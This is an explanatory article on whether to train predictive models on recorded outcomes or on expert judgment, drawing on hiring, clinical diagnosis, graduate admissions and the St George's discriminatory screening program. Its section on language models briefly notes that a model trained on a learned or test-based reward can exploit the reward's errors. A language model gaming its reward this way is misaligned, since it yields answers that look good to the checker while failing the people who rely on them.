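# Training AI on Past Outcomes or on Expert Judgment

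## Two places a training target can come from

A firm that wants software to rank its job applicants must first decide what the software should learn to predict. It can collect the files of past applicants, note which of them succeeded in the job, and train a model to score new applicants by how closely they resemble those who succeeded. Or it can pay experienced recruiters to rate a set of current files, and train a model to reproduce their ratings. Both models turn a résumé into a score, but they may rank the same applicants very differently.

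A training target, or label, is the value that a model learns to predict. Hospitals, courts, lenders, child-protection agencies and chatbot developers all choose whether to take it from what later happened or from a competent person's judgment of the case. Outcomes have usually had the better reputation. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) observe that developers often discard human knowledge when a recorded outcome is available, partly because they believe outcomes are more reliable and partly because expert ratings are expensive to collect. Decades of studies in which statistical rules predicted better than human experts have encouraged organisations to use models in such decisions. Those studies typically assume that the recorded outcome captures everything the decision was meant to achieve, which is often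 untrue.

### Supervised learning and its symbols

Both of the firm's options are forms of supervised learning, which uses labelled data. *The New Associationism* (2026) defines labelled data as pairs of an input and an output. The program begins with a formula that contains adjustable numbers. It computes a guess for each input in the training set, compares the guess with the label and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the errors, repeating this until further changes stop helping. It then applies the formula to inputs that have no label. When the label is a yes or a no, a well-fitted model estimates the proportion of similar training cases that were labelled yes. The procedure does not depend on what the firm hoped to learn, so if the column headed "success" holds managers' opinions, the model predicts those opinions.

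*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses four symbols to describe systems that support human decisions. X is the features, the facts about a case that the model receives. D is what a qualified person decides or judges about the case. Y is an outcome recorded later. Y* is the construct, the thing the decision is really about, which usually isn't recorded.

| | Hiring | Bail | Lending |
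|---|---|---|---|
| X, the features | Fields taken from the résumé | Age and criminal record | Credit history |
| D, the expert's judgment | Interview or reject | Release or detain | Approve or refuse |
| Y, the observed outcome | A manager's performance review | Rearrest | Default on the loan |
| Y*, the construct | Ability to do the job well | Risk of reoffending | Creditworthiness |

An outcome model predicts Y from X, and a model of the judge predicts D from X. Nobody can train or test a model directly on Y*, so high accuracy shows that the model agrees with Y or D, but not how close either is to the construct. The person deciding often knows things that are missing from X, such as what a social worker heard over the telephone. These unobservables cause much of the trouble when outcomes and judgments differ.

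### Outcomes, logged decisions and fresh ratings

Expert judgment in a training set can come from the large stores of decisions that organisations log as their staff work, such as interview invitations, diagnoses and bail rulings. A developer can also commission experts to rate cases specially for training. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that an annotation project normally puts each case before several people and takes the consensus or the majority vote. A log usually holds one person's decision per case, and the cases are not assigned at random. A hotline worker on the night shift, for example, may take very different calls from a colleague who works weekdays. Logged decisions also reflect practical limits. A recruiter with ten interview slots turns down the eleventh-best applicant even without thinking her unfit, while a rater with no slots to fill can record how good she looks.

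*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses both recorded outcomes and expert ratings for 2,497 patients treated after cardiac arrest. For 1,068 of them, the hospital outcome showed whether the patient had recovered. For the other 1,429, doctors had withdrawn or limited life support, or another crisis such as organ failure had intervened, so no one could observe whether the brain would have recovered with continued treatment. In earlier research, three to five experts had read a case summary for each of these 1,429 patients and chosen one of seven probability bands for the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive. Shen and colleagues use these ratings as labels, but treat them as evidence of what experts believe rather than as ground truth. When they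 pushed their model to agree more closely with the experts, it generally became less accurate on the patients whose outcomes were known, so a developer who has both kinds of label must still decide how much weight to give each.

An outcome can itself be a judgment. The label "was hired" records an event that followed the application, but that event was partly the firm's judgment of the applicant. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) uses this label as its measure of quality in a study of a large American company. It defines a high-quality applicant as one who meets the firm's own criteria, "whatever that may be", and accepts the offer. At that company, a team meets after the interviews, grades each candidate on a set rubric and votes. A model that predicts hiring from résumés therefore predicts the vote of a later and better-informed panel, combined with the applicant's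 decision to accept.

Even if the firm waits longer, its target may still be an opinion, because employers commonly use managers' reviews to measure job performance. Medicine has the same difficulty in choosing its trainees. *Artificial or intelligent?* (2018) discusses this as "the criterion problem": there is no consensus on what makes a good doctor, and researchers have often fallen back on supervisors' ratings. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue more broadly that many attempts to predict a seemingly objective target actually replicate human judgment. Using instruments only partly avoids the problem, since they can perform differently for different groups of patients. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024) lists this risk alongside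 the biases of human labellers. Still, a death or a missed loan payment depends far less on anyone's opinion than a performance review does. Because outcomes and judgments differ only in degree, it helps to ask of any label who made the judgment, when they made it, and what they knew at the time.

When a label was made matters because the job may have changed since then. A performance record from 2021 shows how someone did under that year's managers and with that year's tools. If the firm now wants something different from the role, its outcome data describe the old role. Li and colleagues point out that supervised hiring models rely on an implicit assumption that past examples extend to future applicants. With fresh ratings, a firm can give its raters new criteria on Monday and have new labels by Friday. But the raters cannot see how the applicants will turn out, so each rating of future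 success is a forecast, and if the raters misunderstand the new role, their labels will reflect that. Logged decisions have both drawbacks, because they follow old standards and the people who made them did not know the result.

### One hundred unusual résumés

An invented example with numbers shows how the two targets differ. Suppose 100 people with unusual résumés apply for a job, and the features X are the same for all of them. The recruiters also read the cover letters, which the firm does not store as data, and interview the 10 applicants whose letters impressed them. Of all 100 applicants, 30 would do well in the job, including 6 of the 10 they interviewed. Let D = 1 mean that the recruiters interviewed the applicant, and Y = 1 that the applicant would do well if hired. Assume, generously, that the firm learns Y for everyone it interviews, though for no one else.

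- An outcome model has only the 10 interviewed applicants to learn from, and learns P(Y=1 | X, D=1) = 6/10 = 60%.
- A model of the recruiters learns from all 100 decisions, and arrives at P(D=1 | X) = 10/100 = 10%.
- The true chance of success for someone with such a résumé is P(Y=1 | X) = 30/100 = 30%.

Neither model has made an arithmetical mistake. The 60% correctly describes people with unusual résumés whose letters impressed a recruiter, but the model cannot see the letters and so gives the same score to everybody. The arithmetic that connects the figures is

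P(Y=1 | X) = P(D=1 | X) × P(Y=1 | X, D=1) + P(D=0 | X) × P(Y=1 | X, D=0)

or 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.27 = 0.30, after rounding. The 0.27 stands for the 24 good workers among the 90 whom nobody interviewed, and it appears nowhere in the firm's records. It is the recruiters' skill that causes the error here. Had they drawn the ten names by lot, about three of the ten would have done well and the outcome model would have come out right on average. The better people are at using information that the model lacks, the more the resulting outcome data mislead it.

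The 10% figure describes the recruiters accurately, but it reflects the number of interview slots as much as the applicants' merit. With 20 slots, the model of the recruiters would have learned 20% from the same applicants.

A ranking depends on how the groups compare with each other. Suppose there are also 100 applicants with conventional résumés, and the recruiters interview 50 of them. Of those 50, 25 would do well, and of the whole hundred, 40 would. The outcome model then places the unusual résumés above the conventional ones, 60% to 50%, although only 30% of the unusual applicants would do well, compared with 40% of the conventional ones. The model of the recruiters ranks the groups correctly but greatly exaggerates the gap, at 10% to 50%. If 50 of the 100 unusual applicants would do well instead of 30, the outcome model would rank the groups correctly and the model of the recruiters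 would not. Which target does better therefore depends on how many of the 90 unusual applicants who were not interviewed would do well, which the firm does not know.

If the letters were stored as part of X, the model could learn that impressive letters go with a 60% success rate. It still couldn't learn how applicants with dull letters would have done, because the recruiters never interviewed any of them. Most statistical corrections for missing outcomes need some chance of observing a result for every kind of case. A panel of experts could rate all 100 files, but there would be no results to check its ratings of the 90 against.

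### How outcomes fail and how judgment fails

The missing 90 are an instance of selective labels, where outcomes exist only for cases in which someone made a particular decision. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*, and D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting it in microlending, where repayment data existed only for applicants whom a loan officer had approved. A construct gap is the difference between Y and Y*, as when police forces use arrests to measure crime, though many crimes go unobserved. In performative prediction, the forecast changes the result. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that a deployed model is in effect a policy, because it changes what officials do and therefore what happens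 to people. Delay is also a problem, since the result that matters may take years to arrive and developers train on an early substitute. Outcomes also reflect chance. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how to assess decisions, including those of language models, distinguishes a good outcome from a good decision, because the outcome usually depends on how an uncertainty resolves.

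These problems can also compound. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a decision-maker publishes a scoring model, which influences the population it will score, and then sees outcomes only for people whose scores pass the threshold.

Expert judgment has different flaws. It is noisy, meaning that two experts, or one expert on two days, will rate the same file differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that research on expert consistency generally finds it low. Experts also share biases, so even a unanimous panel may be wrong. They lack information, above all about the future, but sometimes also about facts in a database they have no time to search. A polished letter or a fluent answer can also persuade them to give a higher rating when the substance is no better.

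Collecting more data fixes only some of these errors. Chance averages out over many cases, and noise in the ratings averages out over many raters. Errors from selection, a construct gap or a shared bias remain, and a larger training set makes the model more confident in the wrong value.

### The same choice in training language models

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, face this choice in a stage of training called reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts so that the kinds of answers that scored well become more likely. The reward replaces the label as the training target, and the developer has to choose where it comes from.

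In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, it comes from people's judgment. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual sequence. The developer first trains the model on answers that people wrote as demonstrations. Raters then compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give every answer a score r, chosen so that differences in score account for the raters' choices:

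P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

When two answers have equal scores, raters should be equally likely to prefer either one, and when one answer leads by a point, they should prefer it about 73% of the time. Finally, the language model is trained to raise its score from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Liu, Shi and Sun classify fitting the reward model as supervised learning with preferences as the labels. A reward model is thus a model of the judge that predicts D for answers no rater has seen.

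A verifiable reward comes from checking a result. A program compares the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, and returns a 1 or a 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as the dominant approach for building agents and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists its advantages: the program gives the same score every time, it costs almost nothing to run, and developers can reason about what they are training the model to do. A learned reward model, by contrast, is only an approximation, and the language model can exploit its errors. But a verifiable reward requires a checkable result, which open-ended helpfulness mostly lacks.

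The hiring terms also apply here. Passing the tests is Y, good software is Y*, and the size of the construct gap between them depends on who wrote the tests. Selection works differently, because an employer cannot hire all 100 applicants to see who does well, whereas a developer can run 100 candidate answers and record every result. No outcome need be missing within a checkable task, but whole classes of task are left out because nobody can write a check for them. Another difference is that a résumé stays the same while the firm's model scores it, whereas training keeps changing a language model's answers in whatever direction raises the reward. The model tends to end up giving answers that the reward overrates, whether because of the raters' taste or a careless test.

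## Clinical diagnosis and university admissions: models that copy the judge

Psychologists were comparing expert judgment with recorded outcomes decades before machine learning researchers did. After the Second World War, they wanted to know how much a clinician's judgment could add to a statistical forecast of, for example, a patient's response to treatment. Paul Meehl reviewed roughly 20 comparisons between clinicians and statistical formulas in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The formula was at least as accurate as the clinicians every time, as Dawes (1972) recounts in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*. Researchers had expected the formula to set a minimum that experienced clinicians would exceed.

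*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later pooled the studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. The formulas did substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

These studies compare experts with outcome models but leave out the model of the judge, which matters most to an organisation with many expert decisions on file and few outcomes. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested all three on the same patients.

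### Twenty-nine psychologists and 861 patients

Goldberg's *Man versus Model of Man* (1970) reanalysed ratings that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. The ratings covered 861 patients from seven American hospitals and clinics, whose staff had diagnosed each patient as clearly psychotic (out of contact with reality) or clearly neurotic (disturbed, but in contact with it). Every patient had also taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that yields a profile of 11 scores. The psychologists read only these profiles and placed each patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. In the symbols used earlier, the 11 scores are X, the psychologist's rating is D and the staff's diagnosis is Y.

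For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear regression, a formula that multiplies every score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. He chose the weights that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. Psychologists came to call this method bootstrapping. The outcome model has the same form, but it uses the weights that best predict the diagnoses.

He then measured the correlation between each set of predictions and the diagnoses, which psychologists call validity. It is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none. Because validity depends on how predictions vary from patient to patient, a psychologist doesn't get a lower score just for overestimating how common psychosis is.

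| Predictor | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Model of a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Model of that average rating | 0.33 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Outcome model | 0.46 |

Of the 29 models, 25 predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they were built to copy. The advantage held when Goldberg built each model from some of the patients and tested it on the rest. Models built from a seventh of the patients predicted better than the psychologists in 79% of comparisons, and models built from a tenth did so in 72%. The gains were small, about 0.03 on average, but no psychologist beat the corresponding model by much.

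The diagnoses were themselves judgments that hospital staff had made from fuller information. Goldberg also marks only three of the seven samples as "uncontaminated", which in research on tests normally means that the people who set the criterion had not used the test scores. The typical psychologist's correlation was between 0.15 and 0.20 in those three samples but reached 0.43 in two of the others. Some of the apparent accuracy may therefore come from psychologists agreeing with colleagues who had read the same profile. The case for copying the psychologists is also weaker in the uncontaminated samples. The typical model did better than the typical psychologist in the two smaller ones, but in the largest, which had 181 patients, its correlation was 0.13 and the psychologist's was 0.20.

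### How a copy can beat its original

It may seem odd that a model trained only to imitate someone can outperform that person. Goldberg explained it with the lens model equation, which earlier researchers had developed to study how people judge something they can observe only through indirect cues:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- r is the judge's validity, the correlation between D and Y.
- Re is the correlation between Y and the best linear prediction of Y from X. It is the validity of the outcome model, and the "e" stands for the environment.
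- Rs is the correlation between D and the best linear prediction of D from X. It is high when the judge (the "subject") sticks closely to a fixed linear rule.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two linear models. It is high when the judge's weights produce much the same ranking as the best weights.
- C is the correlation between what the two models leave unexplained: the part of Y that the outcome model misses and the part of D that the model of the judge misses.

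A model of the judge applies its rule with perfect consistency, so its Rs is 1. The second term of the equation is then zero, and the model's validity is G·Re.

Suppose that G = 0.8, Re = 0.6, Rs = 0.7 and C = 0.

- The judge scores 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.34.
- The model of the judge scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.
- The outcome model scores 0.60.

The difference of 0.14 between the judge and the copy comes from the judge's inconsistency. A tired clinician may rate the same profile higher on Friday than on Monday, and when C is zero, such shifts are unrelated to the patient's condition and can only lower the correlation. Regression averages them out over many cases and keeps the weights the clinician usually applies.

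The remaining difference of 0.12 between the copy and the outcome model comes from the copy's wrong weights. If the clinician gives one score too much weight, the copy will too. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that a model trained on judges with common misconceptions will reproduce those misconceptions.

Averaging the ratings of several experts also removes noise. In Goldberg's data, Rs rose from 0.77 for a typical psychologist to 0.89 for the average of all 29. That left little noise for a model to remove, and the model of the average did slightly worse than the average itself, 0.33 against 0.35. But the average requires 29 people to read every profile. Where their time is scarce, Goldberg suggests collecting the panel's ratings on some cases and using a model of the average for the rest.

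### When the expert knows something more

The copy loses its advantage over the judge when C is high enough. In the worked example, the judge matches the copy when C is about 0.25. When C is 0.4, the judge scores 0.56 and the copy scores 0.48. When C is above about 0.46, the judge also beats the outcome model.

C can rise because the expert uses a valid pattern that a weighted sum cannot express, such as two scores that are alarming only in combination. Clinicians at the time believed that the MMPI contained such patterns, and Meehl had chosen the task partly for that reason. But C averaged only 0.08 across all patients. It was 0.19 in the sample of 181, where the typical psychologist clearly beat the model.

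C can also rise because the expert has valid information that is missing from X, like the cover letters in the hiring example. Goldberg's psychologists had no such information because they saw only the 11 scores, but a clinician who has met the patient does. Dawes acknowledges that the research he reviews excludes impressions that are hard to code or that a clinician can form only in person. The findings therefore tell us much more about how well people combine a given set of facts than about whether a hospital could do without the interview.

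The best-known exception concerned bankruptcy, a more clear-cut outcome than a diagnosis. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes how Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to use five financial ratios to predict which 30 of 60 firms would fail within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly on average, and models of their judgments 72%. Goldberg then found that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. When he rescaled them and rebuilt the models, 72% of the models beat their loan officers, so the officers' lead had come largely from the form of the data given to the models. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly, more than the average for either the officers or their original models.

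Experts generally perform better than Goldberg's psychologists did. In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2008) analysed lens model statistics from 249 task environments, covering about five decades of research. On average, people's judgments matched outcomes fairly well, with little difference overall between laboratory and field studies. The most effective feedback for people learning a task was information about the task itself. A model that copies a judge offers less improvement when the judge is already consistent and accurate.

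### Graduate admissions and random weights

Robyn Dawes, who worked with Goldberg in Oregon, made the same comparison in his own university's psychology department, using data on 111 graduate students who had entered between 1964 and 1967. In the spring of 1969, the faculty rated the students they knew from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). Dawes used these ratings as the outcome. They were opinions, but he considered them worth predicting because the faculty's impressions largely decided what job a student got.

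The outcome model used three facts: the student's undergraduate grades, the selectivity of the student's college and the score on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a standard American admissions test. Dawes tested the model on students whose results had not been used to set its weights, and its predictions correlated 0.38 with the faculty ratings. The admissions committee's original ratings correlated only 0.19 with them. In *A case study of graduate admissions*, Dawes (1971) concluded that the committee had done worse than two of the conventional measures did alone, and therefore that its attempts to weigh other qualities had made its judgment worse.

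That conclusion is too strong for the data. The committee had changed its rating scale slightly from year to year, and Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students to assess the committee. With so few students, a correlation of 0.19 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.56. Copying a committee can also save it work. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) report in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* that, in the admissions study, a formula could have screened out 55% of the applicants the committee later rejected without losing anyone it accepted.

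In 1971 Dawes thought models of judges did so well because experts follow sound principles but apply them erratically, and the model extracts the principles. A year later he wrote, "I was wrong." He had asked a research assistant to build models with random weights. The researchers fixed only the direction of each measure in advance, so that a higher GRE score, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. For each task they drew 10,000 sets of weights and averaged the validities. They also tried putting all the measures on a common scale and giving each the same weight.

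| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Outcome model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of 90 Illinois students, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

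Random weights matched or beat the models of the judges in three of the four tasks and came within 0.01 in the fourth. Equal weights beat the models of the judges in all four. In a fifth study, a laboratory task about the value of drawn ellipses, the models of the judges beat random weights, 0.89 to 0.84, but equal weights reached 0.97.

This is because modest changes in weights hardly alter a ranking. If two measures, A and B, are unrelated, a formula that counts A twice as heavily as B and one that counts B twice as heavily as A still give predictions that correlate at 0.80. The predictions agree even more closely if A and B tend to rise together, as grades and test scores usually do. Almost any sensible set of weights will therefore come close to the best one.

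A copy can beat its expert, as in Goldberg's study, without having captured any special skill at weighing evidence, because a formula with arbitrary weights would have done about as well. Dawes argues that the expert contributes by knowing what to look for and whether it should raise or lower the prediction. He cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features and then rated the overall severity. The severity ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival.

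Equal weights also beat the outcome model in three of the four tasks. Fitted weights are unstable in small samples, and Dawes says they need 15 or 20 cases for every measure. The Illinois data had 90 students for 10 measures, while the MMPI data, where the outcome model won easily, had 861 patients for 11 scores. An organisation with only a few dozen results may do better to ask its experts which facts matter and add them up with equal weights.

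### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s Dr Franglen, who worked at St George's medical school in London, wrote a program to do the initial sorting of applications (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988, *A Blot on the Profession*). He wanted to reduce the work and remove inconsistencies in how staff handled the forms. He studied how the selectors made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with their grades. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

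In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, told the Commission for Racial Equality that the program discriminated against women and people with non-European names. The commission investigated and found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants each year may have lost the chance of an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program was "not introducing new bias", because it reflected what the selectors already did.

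In the terms of the lens model, Franglen had removed the noise from the selectors' judgments but kept their shared bias. His main check was whether the program agreed with the selectors, so sharing their bias helped it pass. The application form did not ask about race, but the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth.

One advantage of a written program over a committee's habits is that anyone with access can read its rules. But many of the staff at St George's had no idea what the program contained, and those who did know failed to report the bias. The commission recommended that everyone involved in selection find out what such a program contains. It also wanted applicants to state their racial origin on the form, because a school cannot tell whether it is rejecting a group unfairly without knowing how many of that group applied. St George's looked better than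 most schools by the crude measure of who got in, since about 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at the Westminster Medical School.

The school could instead have trained its program on students' later results, which would have given it a standard other than the selectors' opinions. But it would have had results only for the applicants it admitted, and St George's had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places.

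### Why the grades of admitted students mislead

Graduate schools have the same gap in their records, which makes good admission criteria look poor. Dawes described this problem in *Science* in 1975. As he summarises it in his 1979 article, studies of admission can follow only accepted students, who vary less than the applicants did and tend to make up for weakness on one criterion with strength on another.

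Take nine applicants, one for each combination of a test score of 1, 2 or 3 with college grades of 1, 2 or 3. Suppose that later success is simply the sum of the two. Among all nine, the test score correlates 0.71 with success and has no correlation with grades. A university admits the three applicants whose sum is at least 5:

- test 2, grades 3, success 5
- test 3, grades 2, success 5
- test 3, grades 3, success 6

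Among these three, the correlation between the test and success falls to 0.50. One reason is restriction of range, since the group no longer includes applicants with a test score of 1, who would have done worse. The other is that the test score and the grades now have a correlation of −0.50, because anyone who got in with a weaker test score needed top grades. If the applicant with two 3s then accepts an offer elsewhere, the two remaining students do equally well despite their different test scores, so the test appears useless even though it accounts for half of what makes an applicant succeed.

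Real admissions data show both effects. The blog post *GRE utility for graduate school and conditioning on the dependent variable* notes that GRE scores and grades have a weak negative association among admitted students at many universities. According to *How selective are psychology graduate programs?*, doctoral programmes in psychology admit about 11% of applicants on average, which narrows the range of scores considerably. The paper's estimates of the test's validity rise when corrected for this narrower range. Such corrections use the spread of scores among all applicants, which universities have on file, but they assume that the relationship between scores and success also holds for applicants nobody admitted.

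One psychology department provided a more direct test by admitting doctoral students without regard to their GRE scores. *Validity of the GRE without Restriction of Range* (1993) reports that scores varied about as much among its 138 enrolled students as among its 204 applicants. The scores' correlations with performance ranged from 0.55 to 0.70, considerably higher than studies usually report. The result comes from a single department, but it is what Dawes's argument predicts.

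The same problem affects his own comparison at Oregon. All the correlations come from admitted students, so they probably understate how well both the formula and the committee could sort all applicants. The committee's figure is probably understated more, because its ratings decided who got in and the applicants it rated lowest are missing from the data. The Illinois study is less open to this objection. Its 80 judges were graduate students asked to predict other students' grades, and the model of each judge did better than the judge.

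## Résumé screening: predicting who gets hired

Employers, like graduate schools, never find out how the people they turned away would have done. They can partly fill this gap by interviewing some applicants they would normally reject. Li and colleagues studied what this would achieve at a Fortune 500 company, using 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019 for jobs in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science.

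The company's recruiters decide whom to interview without meeting the applicants. The hiring software reduces each application to a fixed set of fields, so recruiters generally don't see a cover letter. They turn down about 95% of applicants. The rest have a first interview, often built around a business problem, and those who do well return for several more with people they might work under. The hiring team then votes. Only about 10% of the people who get a first interview take a job there, and every interview takes skilled staff away from other work.

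### Three models from one set of records

Li and colleagues trained their models on the 48,719 applications from 2016 and 2017, and used the 39,947 later ones to compare the models' choices with the recruiters'. One model learns from all the applicants and mimics the recruiters by predicting whether they would grant an interview. A supervised hiring model learns only from the 2,617 applicants who had interviews, and predicts whether an interviewee would receive and accept an offer. An exploration model makes the same prediction but adds a bonus for applicants who differ from those in its training data.

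The mimic ranks a randomly chosen interviewee above a randomly chosen rejected applicant 77% of the time. The supervised model ranks an interviewee who got the job above one who didn't only 64% of the time. These figures cover different groups of people, but they show why ease of prediction is a bad reason to choose a target, since recruiters' habits may be very regular and still be a poor guide to who will succeed.

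Some developers train on all applicants by counting anyone who wasn't interviewed as a failure. With the 100 unusual résumés from the earlier example, the model would learn a success rate of 6% when the true rate is 30%, because it would count the 24 good workers whom nobody interviewed as failures. Li and colleagues avoided this method because it confuses the recruiter's decision with the quality of that decision.

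### A bonus for uncertainty

The exploration model is a contextual bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best record so far may never discover a better one. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule deals with this by ranking each option on an optimistic estimate of its value:

score = Ê[Y | X] + α·B(X), where B(X) = √((X − X̄)′ V⁻¹ (X − X̄))

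- Ê[Y | X] is the predicted chance that an applicant with features X would be hired after an interview.
- X̄ is the average of the features, so X − X̄ measures how unusual the applicant is.
- V is a matrix that adds up the variation in the features across the training data. Dividing by it gives a larger bonus for a feature that the model has rarely seen.
- α sets the weight on exploration. Li and colleagues used 1.96, the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval.

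To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the only feature is whether someone studied theatre. The training data contain 2,500 interviewees, 100 of whom studied theatre, so X̄ is 0.04 and V is 96. The predicted chance of being hired is 15% for Ana, who did not study theatre, and 8% for Ben, who did.

- Ana's score is 0.15 + 1.96 × 0.04/√96 = 0.158.
- Ben's score is 0.08 + 1.96 × 0.96/√96 = 0.272.

The supervised model would rank Ana first for an interview, and the exploration model would rank Ben first. If the firm went on to interview 400 more theatre graduates and again hired 8% of them, the bonus for people like Ben would shrink and Ana would outscore him, 0.167 to 0.160. If it instead hired 20% of them, the prediction for theatre graduates would rise to 17.6%, and Ben would rank above Ana even without a bonus.

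### Who would get an interview

For the comparison, each model chose as many applicants as the recruiters had interviewed in the same month. The yield is the share of those chosen who would take a job at the firm. For the two models, this share is an estimate because many of the applicants they chose were never interviewed.

| Who chooses | Hiring yield | Black or Hispanic | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
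| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Supervised hiring model | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Exploration model | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants. The supervised model cut their share of interviews by more than half, while the exploration model more than doubled it. The exploration model's yield was still far higher than the recruiters', but somewhat lower than the supervised model's, perhaps because exploring means interviewing some weaker candidates, especially early on.

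The exploration model's bonus depends on every feature, including education and work history, and the model had no instruction to increase diversity. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and sex from the data, it still chose 14% Black or Hispanic applicants, with a small drop in yield. They also tried a quota that made the supervised model's choices match the make-up of the applicant pool, which lowered its yield to about 10%. They attribute that drop to the quota's rigid timing, which required about one Black or Hispanic applicant in each batch of 100, however strong or weak the batch was.

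### Estimating results for people nobody interviewed

Li and colleagues checked the models' advantage in three ways, each of which rests on a different assumption.

The simplest check uses only applicants who had interviews. Suppose the supervised model and the mimic each pick their top half of this group. The firm hired about 17% of the people whom only the supervised model picked, and 7% of those whom only the mimic picked. Interviewees whom the mimic scored higher were no more likely to be hired, and if anything were slightly less likely. But recruiters might still be useful for removing the weakest applicants, who would then be missing from this comparison, just as rejected students are missing from studies of admission tests.

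The second check, propensity weighting, estimates results for everyone a model would choose. It gives more weight to interviewees of a kind that recruiters seldom picked:

estimated yield = (1/N) × Σ Y/p(X)

Here N is the number of applicants the model would choose, p(X) is the chance that recruiters would interview someone with features X, and the sum covers the chosen applicants who had interviews. Suppose a model chooses 1,000 similar applicants. Recruiters interviewed 50 of them, or 5%, and the firm hired 15. Each of the 15 counts as 1/0.05 = 20 hires, which gives 300 hires and a yield of 30%. The 32% and 27% in the table come from this method.

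Weighting works only if the 50 interviewees resemble the other 950. It would fail for the 100 unusual résumés, where recruiters chose people by their letters. Each of the 10 interviewees would count ten times, so the 6 successes would again give the mistaken estimate of 60%. The assumption is more plausible at this company, because recruiters see little that isn't in the models' data, apart from some details that the researchers grouped together, such as which university an applicant attended.

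For the third check, Li and colleagues used the firm's random assignment of applicants to recruiters. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency grants interviews 50% more often than one at the 25th. If recruiters could spot quality that isn't in the data, the stricter ones should have better interviewees. Li and colleagues found no sign of this, which supports the weighting method.

They also looked at applicants who got an interview only because they happened to have a lenient recruiter. The firm hired 8.5% of those with high scores from the supervised model and 5.6% of those with low scores. For the exploration model, the figures were 8.5% and 6.3%. These gaps are in the same direction as the other results, but they are only about as large as their margins of error, so this is the weakest part of the evidence. The percentages are much lower than the 32% and 27% partly because "high"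 here means the top half of scores, while the models select applicants from the top few percent.

### What exploration can recover

Exploration addresses selective labels more directly than propensity weighting does, because it collects the missing outcomes instead of estimating them from existing ones. But Li and colleagues could only simulate exploration with old records. If their model chose 50 theatre graduates and the recruiters had interviewed 5 of them, it could learn only from those 5, whereas in live use the firm would interview all 50.

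Partly for this reason, neither model showed clear signs of learning over the 16 months of the comparison. To see what might happen over a longer period, the researchers altered the data so that Black applicants' chances of being hired rose steadily to 100% during 2018. The exploration model adapted much sooner because it was already selecting more Black applicants for interviews. The supervised model rarely selected them, so it received little data that could correct its outdated estimate. In simulations where a group's chances fell, the exploration model also adapted and selected far fewer applicants from that group.

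Exploration uses up interviews on people the firm expects to reject. It also fills only one of the gaps in the records. Interviewing more theatre graduates shows whether the hiring team would vote for them, but those it votes against never start work, so the firm still does not learn whether the team was right to reject them.

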